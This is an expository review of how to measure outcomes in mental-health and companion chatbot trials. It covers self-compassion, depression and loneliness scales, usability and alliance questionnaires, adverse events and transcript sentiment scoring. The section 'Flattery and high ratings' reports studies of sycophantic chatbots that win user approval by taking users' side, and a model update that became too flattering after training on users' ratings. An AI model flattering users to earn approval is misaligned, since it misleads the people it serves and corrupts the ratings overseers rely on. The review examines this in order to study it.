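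Neff replies that a scale without the harsh half would be incomplete, because she defines self-compassion as a balance of compassionate and uncompassionate responses (*The Self-Compassion Scale*, 2019). She also points to data from 11,685 people in 20 samples, where one general factor accounted for 95% of the reliable variation in scores. In a meta-analysis of 27 randomised trials of self-compassion training, all six subscales improved. On the link with distress, Neff and colleagues argue that being less harsh towards oneself is a large part of how self-compassion protects people.

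Neff's definition of self-compassion doesn't explain why someone's answers to the negative statements have changed. The training trials are better evidence because the positive subscales improved too, although reduced distress could still explain part of the change in the negative ones.

Bourke (2025), in *On the Structure of Self-Compassion*, pooled 27 studies and tested one explanation for why analyses so often find two factors. Some people tend to agree with any statement, which makes the kind and harsh halves of the scale look less opposed than they are. After correcting for this tendency, Bourke found that a model with one general factor fitted the data about as well as a model with two (0.972 against 0.970 on an index where 1 is a perfect fit). This leaves much less reason to prefer two factors, though it doesn't rule them out.

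The total also has a practical advantage over separate scores for the kind and harsh statements. There are 13 of each, so if someone answers every statement one point too high, her score for the kind half rises by a point, her reversed score for the harsh half falls by a point, and her total stays the same.

Swami and colleagues reached a different conclusion with the short form, which 56,968 people in 65 countries completed. After they dropped one statement, a two-factor model fitted best. However, the models they set out to compare did not allow for people who agree with every statement.

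Most of this evidence concerns differences between people, while a chatbot trial measures change within each person. Bourke warns that the two need not have the same structure, and cites early evidence that kind and harsh responses are distinct when researchers follow the same people over time. Trial teams should therefore report the total score and the score for each half. Two chatbots could each raise the total by 0.3, one by raising the kind half by 0.6 and the other by improving the harsh half by 0.6. The first has probably taught people to be kinder to themselves, but the second may only have made them less distressed, and the team would need a separate measure of distress to find out.

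### Caring for Vincent

*Caring for Vincent* (Lee, Ackermans and colleagues, 2019) shows how easily researchers can read too much into a change on this scale. For this experiment, the researchers built Vincent, a scripted chatbot that ran on Facebook Messenger. In one version, it guided users through self-compassion exercises. In the other, its script included mishaps, such as forgetting to pay for its server, and requests for the user's advice. The researchers wanted to know whether people who practised compassion on a chatbot would become more compassionate towards themselves.

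The 67 participants were mostly students, with an average age of 25. They chatted with Vincent daily for two weeks and completed the SCS before and after. The researchers ranked them by starting score and assigned them alternately to the two versions. This balanced the starting scores, but the assignment was not random. They then excluded three people who had spent less than 20 minutes with Vincent in total.

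| Version | SCS before | SCS after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| User cares for Vincent | 3.137 | 3.257 | 0.120 |
| Vincent cares for user | 3.135 | 3.180 | 0.045 |

The gain was statistically significant among people who cared for Vincent (p = 0.029, d = 0.2) but not among the others (p = 0.286), and Lee and colleagues concluded that caring for Vincent was more effective. However, the two gains did not differ significantly when they compared them directly (p = 0.449). The gap between the gains was 0.075 points, with a 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published test result, of about −0.12 to 0.27, so either version could be the better one. The p-value of 0.029 also comes from a one-tailed test, which detects change only in the expected direction. The usual two-tailed test would have given 0.058.

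Everyone in the study used Vincent, so the scores might have risen slightly without it. People who started with below-average self-compassion gained the most (d = 0.57). Lee and colleagues doubted that this was regression to the mean (the tendency of people with extreme scores to score nearer the average next time) because they saw no decline among the high scorers. But their test result for the high scorers points to a small decline, which is what regression to the mean would produce.

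### Self-clones and other language-model systems

Language-model chatbots have so far produced very few results on self-compassion. The most direct come from a self-clone, a chatbot that imitates its user. *CyberSelf* (2026) describes a virtual reality system in which people talk to a double with their own face and a copy of their voice. A language model generates the double's speech. In the self-compassion study, the double expressed the user's own insecurities and the user comforted it, much as people had comforted Vincent.

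In *CyberSelf*, twelve people, mostly PhD students, had one session a week for four weeks and completed a state self-compassion scale before and after each. Their scores rose within every session, and the scores after each session tended to be higher as the month went on. The paper interprets this as a cumulative benefit. A lasting benefit should also appear in the scores before the next session, a week later, but those varied from week to week. The study had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether writing a kind letter to oneself would have worked equally well.

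A second study of the same system measured mood, anxiety, hope and resilience in 24 people before and after a single session, and most scores improved. However, participants had deliberately immersed themselves in a distressing situation before the first questionnaire and could end the conversation once their distress had eased, so some improvement was very likely whatever the double said.

The largest self-clone experiment, *Talking to an AI Mirror* (Shirvani, Liu and colleagues, 2025), did not measure self-compassion. It assigned 180 people to talk for about ten minutes to a chatbot that played either a counsellor or the user's future self. The future-self chatbots, or clones, copied how each person wrote, and one version also copied how they supported a friend. The paper reports higher engagement with the clones, but only among the 64 of 120 clone users who found their clone believable.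 Those 64 users averaged about 25 on the engagement scale, compared with 23.35 for everyone in the counsellor group.

This comparison favours the clones, because it leaves out the people who found them unconvincing and keeps everyone who talked to the counsellor. Clone users as a whole averaged 22.44, slightly below the counsellor group, and the difference was not significant. Some participants' comments also suggest that any clone meant to teach self-compassion may be least convincing to the most self-critical users. One participant found it hard to believe they could ever become such a wise and centred person.

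In *Cloning the Self for Mental Well-Being* (Shirvani, Crowley and colleagues, 2026), 16 mental health professionals and six potential users discussed how to design self-clones safely. One risk the paper describes is that a clone could reinforce a person's harsh beliefs about themselves. Adding the six-statement state form to an experiment the size of the 2025 one would be an easy way to check for this.

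### Depression, anxiety and well-being over two weeks

Alongside the PHQ-9 and GAD-7, researchers commonly use the World Health Organization's five-item well-being index (WHO-5), which also covers the past two weeks.

| Scale | Items | Total | Customary bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 (depression) | 9, each scored 0–3 | 0–27, higher is worse | Mild from 5, moderate from 10, moderately severe from 15, severe from 20 |
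| GAD-7 (anxiety) | 7, each scored 0–3 | 0–21, higher is worse | Mild from 5, moderate from 10, severe from 15 |
| WHO-5 (well-being) | 5, each scored 0–5 | 0–25, higher is better | Below 13 suggests poor well-being |

The WHO-5 items all describe positive feelings, such as being cheerful, calm and rested, so the scale can detect improvement in people who have no symptoms. Many researchers multiply the total by four to get a score out of 100, and readers need to check which scoring a paper uses before comparing results. The PHQ-9 includes a question about thoughts of death or self-harm, so a team that uses it needs someone to read the answers promptly and a plan for responding.

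The bands are useful for describing participants, but they measure change crudely. A drop from 10 to 9 on the PHQ-9 moves a person from "moderate" to "mild", while a drop from 14 to 10 leaves them in the same band.

A better guide is the smallest important change, the smallest improvement that patients would notice and value. Researchers often estimate it by comparing changes in scores with patients' own judgments of whether they feel better. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, cite estimates of about 3.3 points for the PHQ-9 and 3.7 for the GAD-7. An older rule of thumb for the PHQ-9 is 5 points. For the WHO-5, researchers often use 10 points out of 100, or 2.5 on the original scale. These estimates depend on the method and on how ill the patients were at the start, so it matters little whether a result falls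 just above or just below one of them.

An average can also hide who benefited. Suppose 40 people use a chatbot, and 16 of them improve by 6 points on the PHQ-9 while the other 24 improve by half a point on average. The mean improvement is 2.7 points, which falls short of 3.3, yet 40% of the group improved by far more than that. It helps to report how many people in each group passed the threshold, along with the averages. (Whether one person's change is larger than measurement error is a separate question.)

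### The same two weeks, half an hour later

People answering the PHQ-9 rate how often they have had each symptom over the past two weeks, so the scale can hardly register the effect of one conversation. For example, they rate how often they have had little interest or pleasure in doing things as 0 (not at all), 1 (several days), 2 (more than half the days) or 3 (nearly every day).

Suppose a student has felt this way on nine of the past 14 days and correctly answers 2 at 2 p.m. She talks to a chatbot and answers again at 2:30. The two answers cover nearly the same two weeks, with 335.5 of 336 hours in common. The count is still nine days, so the correct answer is still 2, even if the conversation has completely restored her interest in life.

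Now suppose that the benefit lasts and she has no more bad days.

| Second answer | Bad days in the past 14 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Half an hour later | 9 | 2 |
| One week later | 5 | 1 |
| Two weeks later | 0 | 0 |

The PHQ-9 asks about symptoms over the past two weeks, so even a complete and immediate recovery would take two weeks to show up fully in the score. In a study of a single session, the PHQ-9 is useful for describing participants at the start, and a measure of momentary affect or state self-compassion can track the change.

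Longer studies can run into the same problem. At the end of a one-week study, half of the two-week period that the PHQ-9 covers came before the study began. After a three-week study, the scale covers only the second and third weeks, so relief confined to the first week does not affect the score.

### When two depression scales disagree

In a three-week trial of the therapy chatbot ChatMind, Kuta and colleagues found a significant benefit over no treatment on the PHQ-9 but not on a second depression scale, the ODSIS. Results can differ in this way because the scales measure different things. The PHQ-9 covers symptoms such as poor sleep and appetite, while the ODSIS also covers how far depression interferes with a person's life. Someone who starts sleeping better but still avoids friends might therefore improve more on the PHQ-9 than on the ODSIS.

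A trial can also find a significant effect on one scale but not another by chance. Suppose a chatbot has the same real effect on two scales, and the trial has a 50% chance of detecting it on each. If the errors in the two scales were independent, half of all such trials would find a significant effect on only one scale. Errors are usually related when the same people complete both scales, which makes this result less frequent, but it remains common in small trials.

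Measuring more outcomes also raises the chance of a false positive. If a chatbot has no effect and a study tests four independent outcomes at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. The chance is lower when the outcomes are related, but still above 5%. Correcting for multiple tests solves this, but the study then needs more participants to detect a real effect.

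The simpler remedy is to name one primary outcome in a public register before collecting data, and to treat the rest as secondary. The primary outcome should match the chatbot's purpose, such as the PHQ-9 for a chatbot meant to relieve depression over two months, or the SCS total for one meant to make people less hard on themselves. The entry should also specify the scoring and the day of measurement. Otherwise, a team that finds no change in the SCS total could switch to the kind half of the scale and report a success.

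## Measuring the user's experience of the system

At the end of many chatbot trials, researchers ask participants about the chatbot itself. The answers are poor evidence that the chatbot worked, but they can help explain why it failed, for instance because people found it confusing and gave up. They can also reveal harm that a mood scale would miss.

### Usability

John Brooke wrote the System Usability Scale (SUS) in 1986 for systems of any kind. People rate ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The odd-numbered statements are favourable and the even-numbered ones unfavourable, so the researcher subtracts 1 from each answer to a favourable statement and subtracts each answer to an unfavourable one from 5. Here are an invented student's answers, with the statements shortened.

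| Statement | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1. I would use it often | 4 | 3 |
| 2. It is needlessly complex | 2 | 3 |
| 3. It is easy to use | 5 | 4 |
| 4. I would need technical help | 1 | 4 |
| 5. Its functions fit together well | 4 | 3 |
| 6. It is too inconsistent | 3 | 2 |
| 7. Most people would learn it quickly | 5 | 4 |
| 8. It is cumbersome | 2 | 3 |
| 9. I felt confident using it | 4 | 3 |
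| 10. I had to learn a lot first | 1 | 4 |
| **Total** | | **33** |

Multiplying the total by 2.5 gives a score of 82.5 out of 100, which is not a percentage. The average score across several hundred studies of websites, software and devices is about 68.

A text chatbot can easily get a high score on the System Usability Scale (SUS), because anyone who can send a text message can operate one. None of the scale's ten statements is about whether the system understood what the user wrote, so a chatbot that gave the same sympathetic reply to every message might still score very well.

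Researchers at Ulster University published the Chatbot Usability Questionnaire (CUQ) in 2019 to fill this gap. Its 16 statements, again alternately favourable and unfavourable, cover such things as whether the chatbot seemed robotic, made its purpose clear, understood the user, gave relevant replies and coped with mistakes. The score also runs from 0 to 100:

CUQ = [(sum of odd answers − 8) + (40 − sum of even answers)] / 64 × 100

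If the student's answers to the odd-numbered questions add up to 31 and her answers to the even-numbered questions add up to 15, her score is (23 + 25) / 64 × 100 = 75. A charming but often irrelevant chatbot and a stiff but accurate one can both score 75, so a team that wants to improve its chatbot should also look at the answers to individual questions.

### Working alliance

Working alliance is the bond between a person and the therapist or chatbot helping them, together with their agreement on goals and tasks. Researchers usually measure it with the Working Alliance Inventory. The short revised form has 12 statements, four each on goals, tasks and bond, and clients rate how often each is true from 1 (seldom) to 5 (always). In chatbot studies, researchers often change only the therapist's name, replacing it with the chatbot's.

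Researchers measure alliance mainly because it predicts results in human therapy. *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger et al., 2018) pooled 295 studies of face-to-face therapy and found a correlation of 0.28 between alliance and outcome. This link is dependable but modest, accounting for about 8% of the variation in outcomes. The statements about tasks are also useful for software, because if people don't believe that the exercises suit their problem, the developers know what to change.

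The bond statements are harder to apply to a chatbot. One of them is that the chatbot likes the user. Suppose two students have equally friendly and helpful conversations, and both rate the goal and task statements at 4. The first answers the bond statements as she would about a character in a novel, and gives all four a 4. The second reasons that a program can't like anyone, and gives all four a 1. Their overall averages are 4.0 and 3.0, and the difference comes entirely from their views about machines.

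Another bond statement is about feeling that the therapist cares even when the client does things the therapist disapproves of. A high rating is hard to interpret if the chatbot never disapproves of anything. Ratings of agreement on goals have a similar weakness. If a client wants to avoid her brother forever, a therapist might doubt that this is a good goal, and the two would have to work that out. A chatbot that accepts any goal the user types gets a high score without that discussion.

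*Impact of Conversational and Animation Features of a Mental Health App* (Six, Schlesener and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people with depressive symptoms reported an alliance with chatbots and animated agents similar to that in human therapy. Similar scores would show a similar alliance only if people understood the statements the same way in both settings, and even the two students understood them differently. A high alliance score also can't show whether the alliance or the improvement came first, because someone who happens to feel better after a week is likely to think well of the program she was using.

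Some adapted versions avoid part of the problem. The Digital Working Alliance Inventory has six statements, rated from 1 to 7, on topics such as whether the user trusts the app to guide her towards her goals. In a version for internet programmes with a human guide, the goal and task statements refer to the programme and the bond statements refer to the guide, which seems sensible. For a chatbot with no human behind it, the goal and task statements are worth including. A team that also wants the bond statements should report them separately and ask a few pilot participants what they had in mind when they answered.

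### Perceived empathy

Perceived empathy is how much a person feels that the system understood and responded to their feelings. Researchers have often measured it with borrowed questionnaires about doctors or counsellors. The Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale, which Schmidmaier and colleagues published in 2024, has ten statements written for technology, and people answer each on a slider from 0 to 100. Six concern emotional responsiveness, such as whether the system took the person's mental state into account, and four concern understanding and trust, such as whether it understood their needs. People who take the statements literally may still reject a few of them, including one about the system sympathising.

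The empathy a user feels is not the same as the empathy an observer finds in the messages. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial in which a chatbot's messages contained more signals of understanding and care than those of human partners. Two weeks later, only the students who had texted another student were less lonely. However, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) reports that feeling heard helps explain why people felt less lonely after talking to a companion chatbot. Feeling heard may well matter, but researchers have to measure it by asking users, not by counting sympathetic phrases.

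### Satisfaction and interviews

Many teams measure overall satisfaction with the eight-question Client Satisfaction Questionnaire, which comes from health services and gives a total score from 8 to 32. Others ask a single question, such as whether the person would recommend the chatbot to a friend.

Satisfaction scores nearly always come from people who stayed in the study. Suppose 100 people start a study, and the 60 who finish rate the chatbot 4.3 out of 5 on average. If the other 40 would have rated it 2.5, the average for everyone who tried it is about 3.6. A team can reduce this bias by asking for a rating after the first session, when almost everyone is still there, and by sending people who drop out a single question asking why they left. The team still needs the later rating, because a chatbot's appeal may fade with repeated use. Participants may also rate a system more favorably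 out of politeness when its makers are present.

Interviews can reveal problems that questionnaire writers didn't anticipate. They should include people who quit and people whose scores got worse, and should cover particular moments ("Tell me about a time it got something wrong") before general opinions. Two researchers then usually sort the answers into themes independently and report how often they agreed. A simple percentage can be misleading, because if each researcher attached a theme to 9% of the answers at random, they would still agree on about 84% of them, mostly answers where neither saw the theme. Cohen's kappa is a better figure to report because it corrects for the agreement expected by chance.

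### A moving face and a depression score

The trial by Six and colleagues measured both experience and symptoms in 209 college students. The students used AirHeart, an app that teaches cognitive behavioural therapy skills, every other day for two weeks. A virtual coach, whose looks they could customise, guided them. The researchers randomly varied whether the coach moved and gestured or stood still with a blank face, and whether students could answer its questions aloud or only listen. All four versions of the app had the same modules, journal and mood tracker.

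Students rated the app on the mHealth App Usability Questionnaire, which has 21 statements and gives three scores. The effect sizes below were calculated from the published averages and standard deviations.

| Score | Moving coach | Still coach | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of use and satisfaction | 39.91 | 23.35 | 1.71 |
| Arrangement of information | 30.97 | 17.27 | 1.92 |
| Usefulness | 32.21 | 22.17 | 1.05 |

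These differences are very large, and the largest is the hardest to explain, because animating the coach's face can't have changed how the menus were arranged. Perhaps the blank, motionless coach made such a bad impression that it affected students' answers to every other question, which psychologists call a halo effect. The data may also contain an error, since the paper has other inconsistencies. Its abstract gives a test statistic of 3,667.62 for usefulness, but its table gives 39.91, and only the table's figure is plausible given the averages. The usability tables count 46 students as depressed, but the paper also reports that 63 depressed students criticised the coach's voice. The direction of the usability result is probably right, but its size needs confirming.

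Being able to talk to the coach made almost no difference to any of the three scores, and the students' written suggestions help explain why. Of the 170 who gave a usable answer, 102 complained of a robotic voice or manner. Complaints about a lack of personalisation came more often from students who could talk to the coach (27) than from those who couldn't (14), perhaps because being invited to speak led them to expect replies that reflected what they said. One student wrote that the replies stayed the same whether or not the student had responded.

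Depression scores on the PHQ-8 (the PHQ-9 without its question about self-harm) fell from 6.35 to 5.50 on average, and neither feature significantly affected the fall. This null result is fairly informative. The published test of change over time implies that individual changes had a standard deviation of about 3.9 points, which gives a margin of error of about 1.05 points for any difference between the moving and still versions. The observed difference was not significant, so it must have been smaller than that. The confidence interval therefore extends to a benefit from animation of at most about 2 points, well below the 3.3 that patients tend to notice. A team that had measured only usability could have concluded that the treatment was much better.

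Six and colleagues also conclude that the app itself reduced depression, stress and rumination. The trial can't establish this, because it had no group without the app. They also left out anyone who completed fewer than two modules or skipped the final survey, so both the symptom scores and the usability ratings exclude students who dropped out.

### Pleasant conversations and more loneliness

In the AirHeart trial, the version people liked more was no worse for anyone's symptoms. The largest experiment on personal conversations with AI had a less reassuring result. For *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, a working paper from the economics network CESifo, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked half of a sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days. They could choose the tool and talk about their day, feelings, goals or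 worries. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, a *Fortune* article, that 12,365 people took part and that the group given this task rated their AI conversations as pleasant, more so on average than the control group rated theirs.

Compared with the control group, the same people became lonelier and less satisfied with their lives. They also reported more depressed feelings and ate more dinners alone.

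According to the registry entry, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), the control group continued their usual AI use and privately noted any day they discussed personal matters with an AI. The experiment therefore tested the effect of being asked to have more such conversations. The main analysis in the team's advance plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), compares everyone by assigned group, including people who ignored the request. This keeps the comparison fair but probably understates the effect on people who complied.

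The pleasantness ratings are weaker evidence than the loneliness scores. In the study's *Questionnaire*, people rate their personal conversations with AI from 0 (very unpleasant) to 10 (very pleasant), or choose "not applicable" if they had none. The people in the control group who gave ratings had mostly sought out such conversations themselves, so one would expect them to enjoy the conversations more than people who were assigned to have them. Their ratings were lower, which is some evidence that the assigned conversations really were pleasant. But people who disliked the assigned conversations may have stopped early and skipped the question. Osmonbekov also writes that participants thought the conversations went better than they would have with a human, but the questionnaire had no question about this.

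The loneliness measures were a single 0-to-10 rating and the UCLA-3, whose three questions cover lacking company, feeling left out and feeling isolated (total score 3 to 9). The UCLA-3 questions had no recall period at the start but covered the past two weeks at the end, so a change within one group would be hard to interpret. But both groups answered the same wording each time, so the comparison between them at the end is still valid.

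The abstract gives the direction of each effect but not its size, so it doesn't show how much lonelier people became. In a sample this large, even a tiny effect can be statistically significant. Fréget and colleagues planned a sample large enough to detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. If loneliness ratings have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, that is 0.15 points, the same as if 15 in every 100 people had answered one point higher and the rest had not changed. An effect of that size would hardly matter to one user, though it could matter across millions. The result is still hard to dismiss because the outcomes all moved in the same direction, including the number of dinners eaten alone, which people can count.

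The plan gave reasons to expect either benefit or harm. Talking to an AI might help people put worries into words and then turn to others. It might also encourage brooding or replace time with other people. The increase in dinners eaten alone best fits the AI replacing company, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of dwelling on one's concerns every day. A comparison group that wrote a diary would have helped separate the two.

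Kraut and Yang (2026, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*) randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The 14-day group was less lonely than the one-day group at the end (a standardised effect of −0.10, p = 0.03) and two weeks after people had resumed using AI (−0.16, p = 0.02). Most participants used AI mainly for productivity, so its emotional tone is unlikely to fully explain the difference. Perhaps people went back to asking colleagues and friends for help.

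In a week-long experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, people felt less lonely after each session with a chatbot, and less lonely than the control group on four of the seven days. This is compatible with the French result, since a person can feel better after every conversation and still see less of her friends by the end of the month. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults for a year and found that greater use of social chatbots predicted more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation, but not on a broader measure of social connection. Studies lasting several weeks should measure loneliness with more than one question and also count meetings and meals with other people.

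### Flattery and high ratings

A chatbot can earn high ratings through sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear, whether or not it is true or good for them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people in total, including one in which participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives. In both experiments, some people got replies that took their side and others got replies that did not. Those who got the sycophantic replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the replies as better, trusted the system more and were more willing to use it again.

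Rathje and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with political opinions in *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence*. Their 3,285 participants preferred chatbots that agreed with them, and brief conversations with these chatbots made their views more extreme and more certain. Participants also judged the agreeable chatbots to be unbiased and the disagreeing ones to be highly biased, so asking users whether a chatbot was fair won't reveal that it was sycophantic.

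In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because it had made the model too flattering. The company later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the safeguards against flattery. Small-scale tests with users had looked favourable before the release.

Flattery from a chatbot can raise users' ratings of satisfaction, perceived empathy and alliance together, so agreement among the three scales doesn't show that the chatbot is helping. Suppose people discuss a quarrel with a friend with one of two chatbots. The first takes their side and gets an average rating of 4.5 out of 5. The second asks how the friend might see it and gets 3.9. Two weeks later, 20% of the first group and 35% of the second have spoken to the friend. A team that had collected only ratings would mistakenly choose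 the first chatbot.

In the French questionnaire, people who had discussed a conflict rated whose side the AI seemed to take, from 0 (entirely the other people's) to 10 (entirely their own). If satisfaction rises steadily with this rating, the satisfaction scores are suspect. The question only captures flattery that people notice, so the team should also choose an outcome that agreement alone can't improve, such as whether people did what they had planned.

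### Asking about bad experiences

Averages can hide harm as well as benefit. If 94 people rate a chatbot 4.5 and six rate it 1, the mean is still 4.3. Researchers therefore need to ask about bad experiences directly and report how many people had each one.

| Experience | A possible question | When to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling worse | Did this conversation leave you feeling worse? If so, how long did that last? | After each session, and the next day if the answer is yes |
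| Feeling dismissed | Did the chatbot brush aside something that mattered to you? | After each session |
| Dependence | How hard would it be to go a week without it? Did you turn to it when you could have talked to someone you trust? | Weekly, and after the study ends |
| Less contact with others | On how many of the past seven days did you meet friends or relatives? | Before the study and at the end, in every group |

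These questions don't form a validated scale, so it is better to report each answer separately than to add them up. Dependence needs particular care because someone who depends on the chatbot will probably also rate it highly for satisfaction and bond. The French team asked people how much money they would want to give up AI for a week, but a high price may only mean that someone needs it for work. Researchers can also use existing scales. A four-week trial with 981 people, described in Agarwal (2025), measured emotional dependence and problematic use, and people who used the chatbot more each day scored higher on both. The researchers did not assign the amount of use, so dependence may have led to heavy use rather than the reverse.

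For longer trials, the Negative Effects Questionnaire gives wider coverage. It lists unwanted effects of psychological treatment, including dependence on the treatment and loss of hope. For each effect, participants report whether it happened, how badly it affected them and whether they think the treatment caused it. The questionnaire was designed for treatment by human therapists, so some questions need rewording for a chatbot.

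An adverse event is anything harmful or unwanted that happens to a participant during the study, whether or not the chatbot caused it. It counts as serious if it involves death, danger to life, a hospital stay or lasting disability. Severity means how intense the event was, so a terrible headache can be severe without being serious. A single precautionary night in hospital is serious even if the symptoms were mild. For each event, the team should record the date, what happened, how severe it was, whether it was serious, what was done about it and how it ended. A clinician from outside the team should judge whether the chatbot could have contributed. Someone must also read the reports promptly, as with answers to the PHQ-9's question about self-harm.

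Researchers have to look equally hard for signs of crisis in every group. If they search chatbot transcripts but the comparison group only reads leaflets, which leave no transcripts to search, they will find more crises among chatbot users even if both groups had the same number. Asking everyone the same questions on the same days avoids this, and researchers can separately report anything they learn only from transcripts.

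Finding no adverse events in a small study is weak evidence of safety. If none of 60 participants has a given bad reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about 5%, because at that rate there is about a 5% chance of seeing no cases (0.95⁶⁰). As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the rate is 3 divided by the number of participants, so ruling out a reaction that affects one user in a hundred would take about 300 participants with no cases.

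## Reading emotional change from transcripts and behaviour

Some researchers also look for emotional change in what people write to the chatbot. Questionnaires record how people feel only when they stop to answer them, while transcripts cover the whole conversation and require no extra effort from participants.

### Turning a conversation into a number

The researcher splits the conversation into messages and uses software to score the sentiment of each of the user's messages, meaning how negative or positive it is. Here are an invented student's messages about a failed exam, scored from 0 (very negative) to 10 (very positive).

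| Message | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| 1. I failed statistics and I feel like an idiot. | 1 |
| 2. Everyone else passed. I can't tell my parents. | 2 |
| 3. I did study, but I left the hard chapters until last. | 4 |
| 4. There's a resit in June, I suppose. | 5 |
| 5. I could ask Mara to go over chapter six with me. | 6 |
| 6. Thank you, that's really helpful! | 9 |

The simplest measure of change is the last score minus the first, which is 9 − 1 = 8. The average of the last three scores minus the average of the first three is 6.67 − 2.33, or about 4.3. A straight line fitted through all six scores rises 1.5 points per message, or about 7.6 points from start to finish. Since these methods can give such different figures for the same conversation, the team should choose one before looking at the data.

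The student's last message is mostly politeness. Without it, the difference between the first and last messages falls from 8 to 5, while the slope only falls from 1.5 to 1.3. A slope is therefore safer when conversations are long enough to fit one.

Several kinds of software can produce the scores. The oldest kind counts words from lists of positive and negative terms. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Large Language Model–Derived Outputs as Psychological Measures* that this method ignores context, so "not happy" counts as a happy phrase. Ye and colleagues used a classifier, which estimates the probability that a message is negative, neutral or positive. They multiplied these probabilities by 0, 5 and 10 and added the results. A message with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 scores 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. The formula's weakness is that it partly measures the classifier's confidence,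 so "I'm a bit disappointed" and "I'm devastated" could both score close to 0 if both are clearly negative.

Researchers can also ask a large language model for a rating, but the result depends on the instructions. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) compared the first three and last three user messages in conversations with the company's chatbot and found that sentiment rose slightly on average. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025), the company told the scoring model to ignore the subject and rate only the feeling expressed. Under this rule, "I feel such peace thinking about death" counts as positive. Anthropic also acknowledges that people may describe a problem first and then discuss it in more neutral language, which would raise the score even if they felt no better.

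### Chatting compared with journaling

Heffner, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence*, combined sentiment scores with ratings of happiness. 334 people chatted with GPT-4, which the researchers had instructed to be empathic and therapeutic, and 193 people wrote journal entries. Both groups had the same twelve topics, including gratitude, guilt, depression and hurt feelings.

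The journal writers covered all the topics in random order and wrote for at least a minute on each. The chat users had three conversations of four to six minutes each, on randomly chosen topics. After every entry or conversation, people rated how happy they were at that moment from 0 (very unhappy) to 100 (very happy).

People were happier after chatting than after journaling on nine of the twelve topics, and the gap was largest on negative topics. The paper's model, which adjusts for age, sex, education and depression, implies that the chatbot had almost no advantage on gratitude, where journal writers were happiest, and an advantage of about 18 points on hurt feelings, where they were least happy.

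These figures compare how happy the two groups were afterwards, so they don't show how much anyone's happiness changed. The paper describes random assignment of topics but not of people. Women made up 62% of the journal writers but 43% of the chat users, who were also almost eight years older on average. The adjusted model accounts for these differences, but not for any that the researchers didn't record. Heffner and colleagues also excluded 48 of the 382 people who started in the chat group, some of them for not completing all three conversations, but only 7 of 200 journal writers. If people who disliked the chatbot were more likely to quit, the remaining chat users would look happier than the full group would have.

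A bigger problem is that journal writers rated their happiness after about one minute on a topic, while chat users rated theirs after about five. Suppose people usually rate their happiness at 65, but writing about hurt feelings lowers it to 40 and writing about gratitude raises it to 70. If half of any such change fades over the next four minutes, the ratings become 52.5 and 67.5. Even if the chatbot had no effect, the chat group would then seem 12.5 points happier after discussing hurt feelings and 2.5 points less happy after discussing gratitude, which is close to the pattern in the study.

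The transcripts have the same ambiguity. Users' sentiment rose by 0.94 points per message on negative topics and fell by 0.37 on positive ones. Heffner and colleagues suggest that people gradually adopted the chatbot's positive tone. But a question about guilt or a perfect day pushes the first message towards one end of the scale, and later messages may drift back towards neutral, much as extreme scores regress to the mean. The rise was steeper than the fall, so the chatbot's tone may also have contributed.

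Heffner and colleagues checked whether the chat users had approached the task differently from the start, perhaps because talking to an AI was novel. They compared each chat user's first message, written before the chatbot replied, with the complete journal entries. The first messages and journal entries were about equally long (13.2 and 12.1 words, excluding common words such as "the"), did not differ significantly in sentiment on any topic, and were very similar in content.

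This is good evidence that both groups began by writing much the same things, but it doesn't show whether they felt equally happy at that point or what happened in the extra four minutes. A follow-up could assign people at random, ask everyone for a rating before they begin, and have the journal writers spend five minutes on each of three topics.

### Do "prediction errors" explain the happiness?

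Heffner and colleagues also tried to explain why some conversations left people happier than others. In earlier experiments with gambling games, people's happiness depended less on how much they won than on whether they won more than they expected. The researchers applied this idea to language using what they call sentiment prediction errors:

- The first error is the sentiment of the user's first message minus 5, the neutral midpoint.
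- Each later error is the sentiment of that message minus the sentiment of the first message.
- Predicted happiness is a baseline, plus 2.20 times the first error, plus 0.55 times the average of the middle errors, plus 0.97 times the last error.

For the student who failed the exam, the first error is 1 − 5 = −4. The middle errors are 1, 3, 4 and 5, which average 3.25, and the last is 9 − 1 = 8. Her predicted happiness is therefore −8.8 + 1.8 + 7.8, or about 0.7 points above the baseline. Without the thank-you message, it would be about 2.5 points below.

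The first and last errors significantly predicted happiness, while the middle ones fell just short of significance. The researchers had fitted the model only to chat users, but it also worked reasonably well for the journal writers, with a correlation of 0.47 between its predictions and their average happiness. Predictions for individual conversations were much less precise, with a typical error of 23 points on the 100-point scale.

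The model doesn't show that expectations matter, however. The researchers never asked people what they expected, because doing so would have interrupted the conversation. They assumed that people expected a neutral tone at first and then the tone of their own first message. With these assumptions, the expectations drop out of the formula when it is rearranged:

Predicted happiness = baseline − 11 + 0.68 × first + 0.55 × middle + 0.97 × last

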